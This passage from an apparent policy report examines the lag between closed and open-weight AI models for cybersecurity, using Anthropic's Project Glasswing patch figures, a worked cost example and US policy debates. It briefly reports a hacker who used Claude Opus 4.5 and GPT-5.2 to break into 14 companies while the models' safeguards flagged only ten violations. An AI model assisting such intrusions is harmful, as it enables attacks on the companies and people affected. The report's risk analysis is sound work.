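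| Rules for hosts | Published weights to wide hosted use | Refusals by each host, and use that moves elsewhere |

Poor security can eliminate the window. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama leaked one week after Meta made it available to researchers on request. A lack of known thefts is weak evidence of good security, because a government or criminal group that stole a model would have reason to keep the theft secret.

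Chip controls and limits on distillation could both lengthen the lags of later models. To separate their effects, researchers would need to know when each developer lost access to American models and how much compute it had at the time. Without that information, they could not tell whether a longer lag after a crackdown on suspicious accounts came from the crackdown or from a shortage of chips.

Researchers evaluating limits on open release should track the best open model from any developer. One company's restraint, such as Moonshot's with Kimi K3.1 Pro, has little effect if another company releases an equally good model.

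After a model is published, a government could still require companies that host it to identify customers, keep logs or block requests for help with attacks. These rules would affect the many people who can't run a large model themselves.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of staged access. In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, which opened the model to 11 founding partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Just Security reports that at least one group still gained unauthorised access through one of Anthropic's vendors.

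In about six weeks, the partners and Anthropic found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also searched for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, where volunteers often do the repairs. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were high or critical, so the model had overrated the severity of about three in ten of the real flaws.

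The people who maintain these projects could not keep up. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the May totals for reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

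The share of reported flaws that had been patched rose from 6% to 12%, but the number still waiting for a patch tripled. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down. In October, Anthropic launched a free, opt-in scanning service, and its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) calls human checking the bottleneck.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical and counts just 217 fixes. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair. The larger figure is the better measure of progress. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws.

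VulnCheck's doubts about quality are harder to dismiss. Anthropic's dashboard gives a 94.2% rate of real flaws, but this covers only the 6,376 candidates that outside firms reviewed, a sixth of the total. It also counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. VulnCheck found that the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports sent to them as not being vulnerabilities. They had rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

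VulnCheck linked 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited two of them. According to Just Security, attackers have historically exploited 5 to 6% of known flaws, which would be 22 to 27 of these. VulnCheck suspects that the flaws were not very useful to attackers. They may also have been fixed in time, or attackers may not have tried to use them yet.

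In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking outsiders to trust figures without details. Anthropic's ledger partly addresses this by listing a hash for each finding. The hash is a digital fingerprint of the description, so anyone can check later that the details haven't changed, but they can't tell from the hash whether the flaw was worth finding.

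These figures exclude fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products, so the open-source record probably makes Glasswing look slower than it was. Companies can fix their own code much faster. Customers of another Anthropic tool used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

The dates don't show whether staged access delayed a matching open model. GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 80 days after it released Fable 5 to the public. If Z.ai needed access to a public model of that class, withholding one for two months may have given defenders up to two extra months. If Z.ai would have reached that level anyway through its own training, the restriction didn't delay uncontrolled use, although the partners still had a head start.

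### How long repairs take

Defenders outside Anthropic had those 143 days to find a flaw, confirm it, write a patch and get users to install it.

Suppose a flaw takes 20 days to find and another 30 to confirm and report. If the maintainer patches it in two weeks and users install the patch over the next 45 days, the repair is complete on day 109. If the maintainer takes the full 90 days that disclosure rules normally allow and installation takes 60, it is complete on day 200, or 57 days too late.

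Anthropic puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but in May only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported had patches. If the average covers just those 75, it is too low because it leaves out the flaws still waiting for a patch. Lags look too short for the same reason when analysts leave out closed models that no open model has matched. According to Just Security, patches are usually installed weeks to months after release, a delay that Anthropic's dashboard doesn't measure.

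The dashboard totals imply about 3.2 new patches a day between May and November, compared with 21 new reports a day. At that pace, another month of delay would have allowed about 100 more patches, and clearing the November backlog would take nearly four years. Some of the backlog may never need fixing, but these figures suggest that more reviewers and maintainers would have helped more than an extra month of delay.

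Publishing a fix can create a risk because it shows attackers where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn unshipped Firefox fixes into working attacks. They recommended keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, then shipping them with less delay. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, which Ament and colleagues think may still be too slow. They don't claim that open models favour attackers overall.

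Some defences help even if a particular patch arrives late. Anthropic's May update recommends safer default settings, multi-factor authentication, and detailed logs. A company can start on these before anyone has found the flaw that a future attacker will use.

### A lag of 3 months or 12

A hypothetical case shows how the length of the lag can change a decision. A water company needs nine months to replace a vulnerable control system. Once an open model can attack the old system, the company expects to lose an average of $2 million a month until the replacement is complete. Isolating the old system from the internet in the meantime would cost $1 million and prevent 80% of the losses.

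| | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Months at risk before replacement | 6 | 0 |
| Expected loss without isolation | $12 million | $0 |
| Loss that isolation prevents | $9.6 million | $0 |
| Net benefit of isolation | $8.6 million | −$1 million |

If the company knew the lag would be three months, it should isolate the system, but with a known lag of 12 months it should save its money.

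Now suppose there is a 25% chance that the lag is three months and a 75% chance that it is 12. Isolating the system costs $1 million and prevents an expected $2.4 million of losses. It pays for itself as long as the chance of the short lag is above about 10%. A manager who looked only at the average lag, 9.75 months, would leave the system connected, because the replacement takes less time than that.

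The forecast gives a 10% chance that an open model will match the January 2027 model within three months, and roughly an 85% chance that one will do so before defenders finish the nine-month replacement. Although the median estimate is five and a half months, a defender who wants to be 90% sure of finishing first has about three.

The value of a restriction also depends on what defenders would do with the extra time. Without isolation, lengthening a three-month lag by two months would save the water company $4 million. Adding the same two months to a 12-month lag would save it nothing, while people with legitimate uses for the model would still have to wait.

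### The case for publishing weights

Restricting access to the strongest models also keeps some defenders from using them. Glasswing's partners were mainly American, and Just Security reports that European allies felt sidelined. A foreign government or small security company can study its own systems with an open model without waiting for an invitation. Hugging Face used one when closed models refused to help it analyse an attack. Z.ai, which publishes open models, has a disclosure ledger that lists 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

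An organisation that runs a model on its own machines can also keep its code and customers' records private. Researchers can examine and alter the model directly, and competition between hosts gives customers a cheaper alternative to the closed companies. Bernardi and colleagues include outside scrutiny and less concentrated power among the benefits of openness, but they also note that people have already used open-weight models to make sexual deepfakes and child abuse images.

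Whether a particular release does more harm than good depends partly on what attackers could do without it:

added risk = expected harm with the open model − expected harm with existing tools

Existing tools include closed models with imperfect safeguards. Uren describes a hacker of modest skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations, partly because authorised security testing and crime can look the same. An open model of similar ability would have added little risk in that case.

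GLM-5.3 is a harder case for supporters of open release. While acknowledging that defenders can use it too, Fasano and colleagues judged that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that judgement, but attackers had no open model of comparable ability before August.

A slightly better model released after GLM-5.3 adds little risk compared with GLM-5.3. If evaluators compare each release only with the one before, every release could pass the test even as the total risk increases substantially. Evaluators should also compare each release with the tools available on some fixed earlier date.

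Lambert argued against a general ban in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He welcomed a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models as a good balance between safety and openness. He also guessed that a model like Mythos might have 8 trillion parameters and need around 100 data-centre processors, at about $10,000 a day, which would prevent most people from running it.

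Lambert offered those figures only as rough guesses, and they proved too reassuring. GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks less than five months later, with about a tenth as many parameters. He allowed that hacking might be a "red line" beyond which publishing weights becomes morally grey, and suggested monitoring that skill if defences turned out to be weak. This part of his argument looks stronger after GLM-5.3. He expects a country that bans open models to lose its influence over the technology, because developers elsewhere would continue to publish.

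By late June, Uren thought the debate over restricting Mythos was moot. He called keeping such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to prepare for a world where everyone has one on their desk. He was early. Defenders had two more months before GLM-5.3, and probably more than a year before a gaming graphics card could run anything similar. But his advice to strengthen government and private systems would have been right whether defenders had two months or more than a year.

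### US policy

The US government has so far mostly monitored open models rather than restricted them. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against limiting the release of model weights at that time and recommended monitoring the risks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models.

Mythos Preview put pressure on the White House's policy of leaving safeguards to the companies. By the first half of May 2026, Just Security reports, the White House was considering an executive order on vetting new models before release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had agreed with three more developers to test their models before release. The administration was also reportedly resisting Anthropic's plan to add 70 organisations to Glasswing. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison,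 2026) reports that Anthropic was nevertheless expanding the project by early June.

A commentary in Lawfare accepts that some government review is probably necessary but warns against an arbitrary process with unknown standards and contested legal authority. Approval might then depend on a company's relationship with officials as much as on safety. The commentary adds that reviewing public releases could miss serious risks from models that companies use only internally.

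Testing before release also requires the developer's cooperation, and the strongest open models come mainly from China. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the model. It published its findings on GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out. Defenders can learn what they face from such assessments, but by then anyone who wanted the weights could already have a copy.
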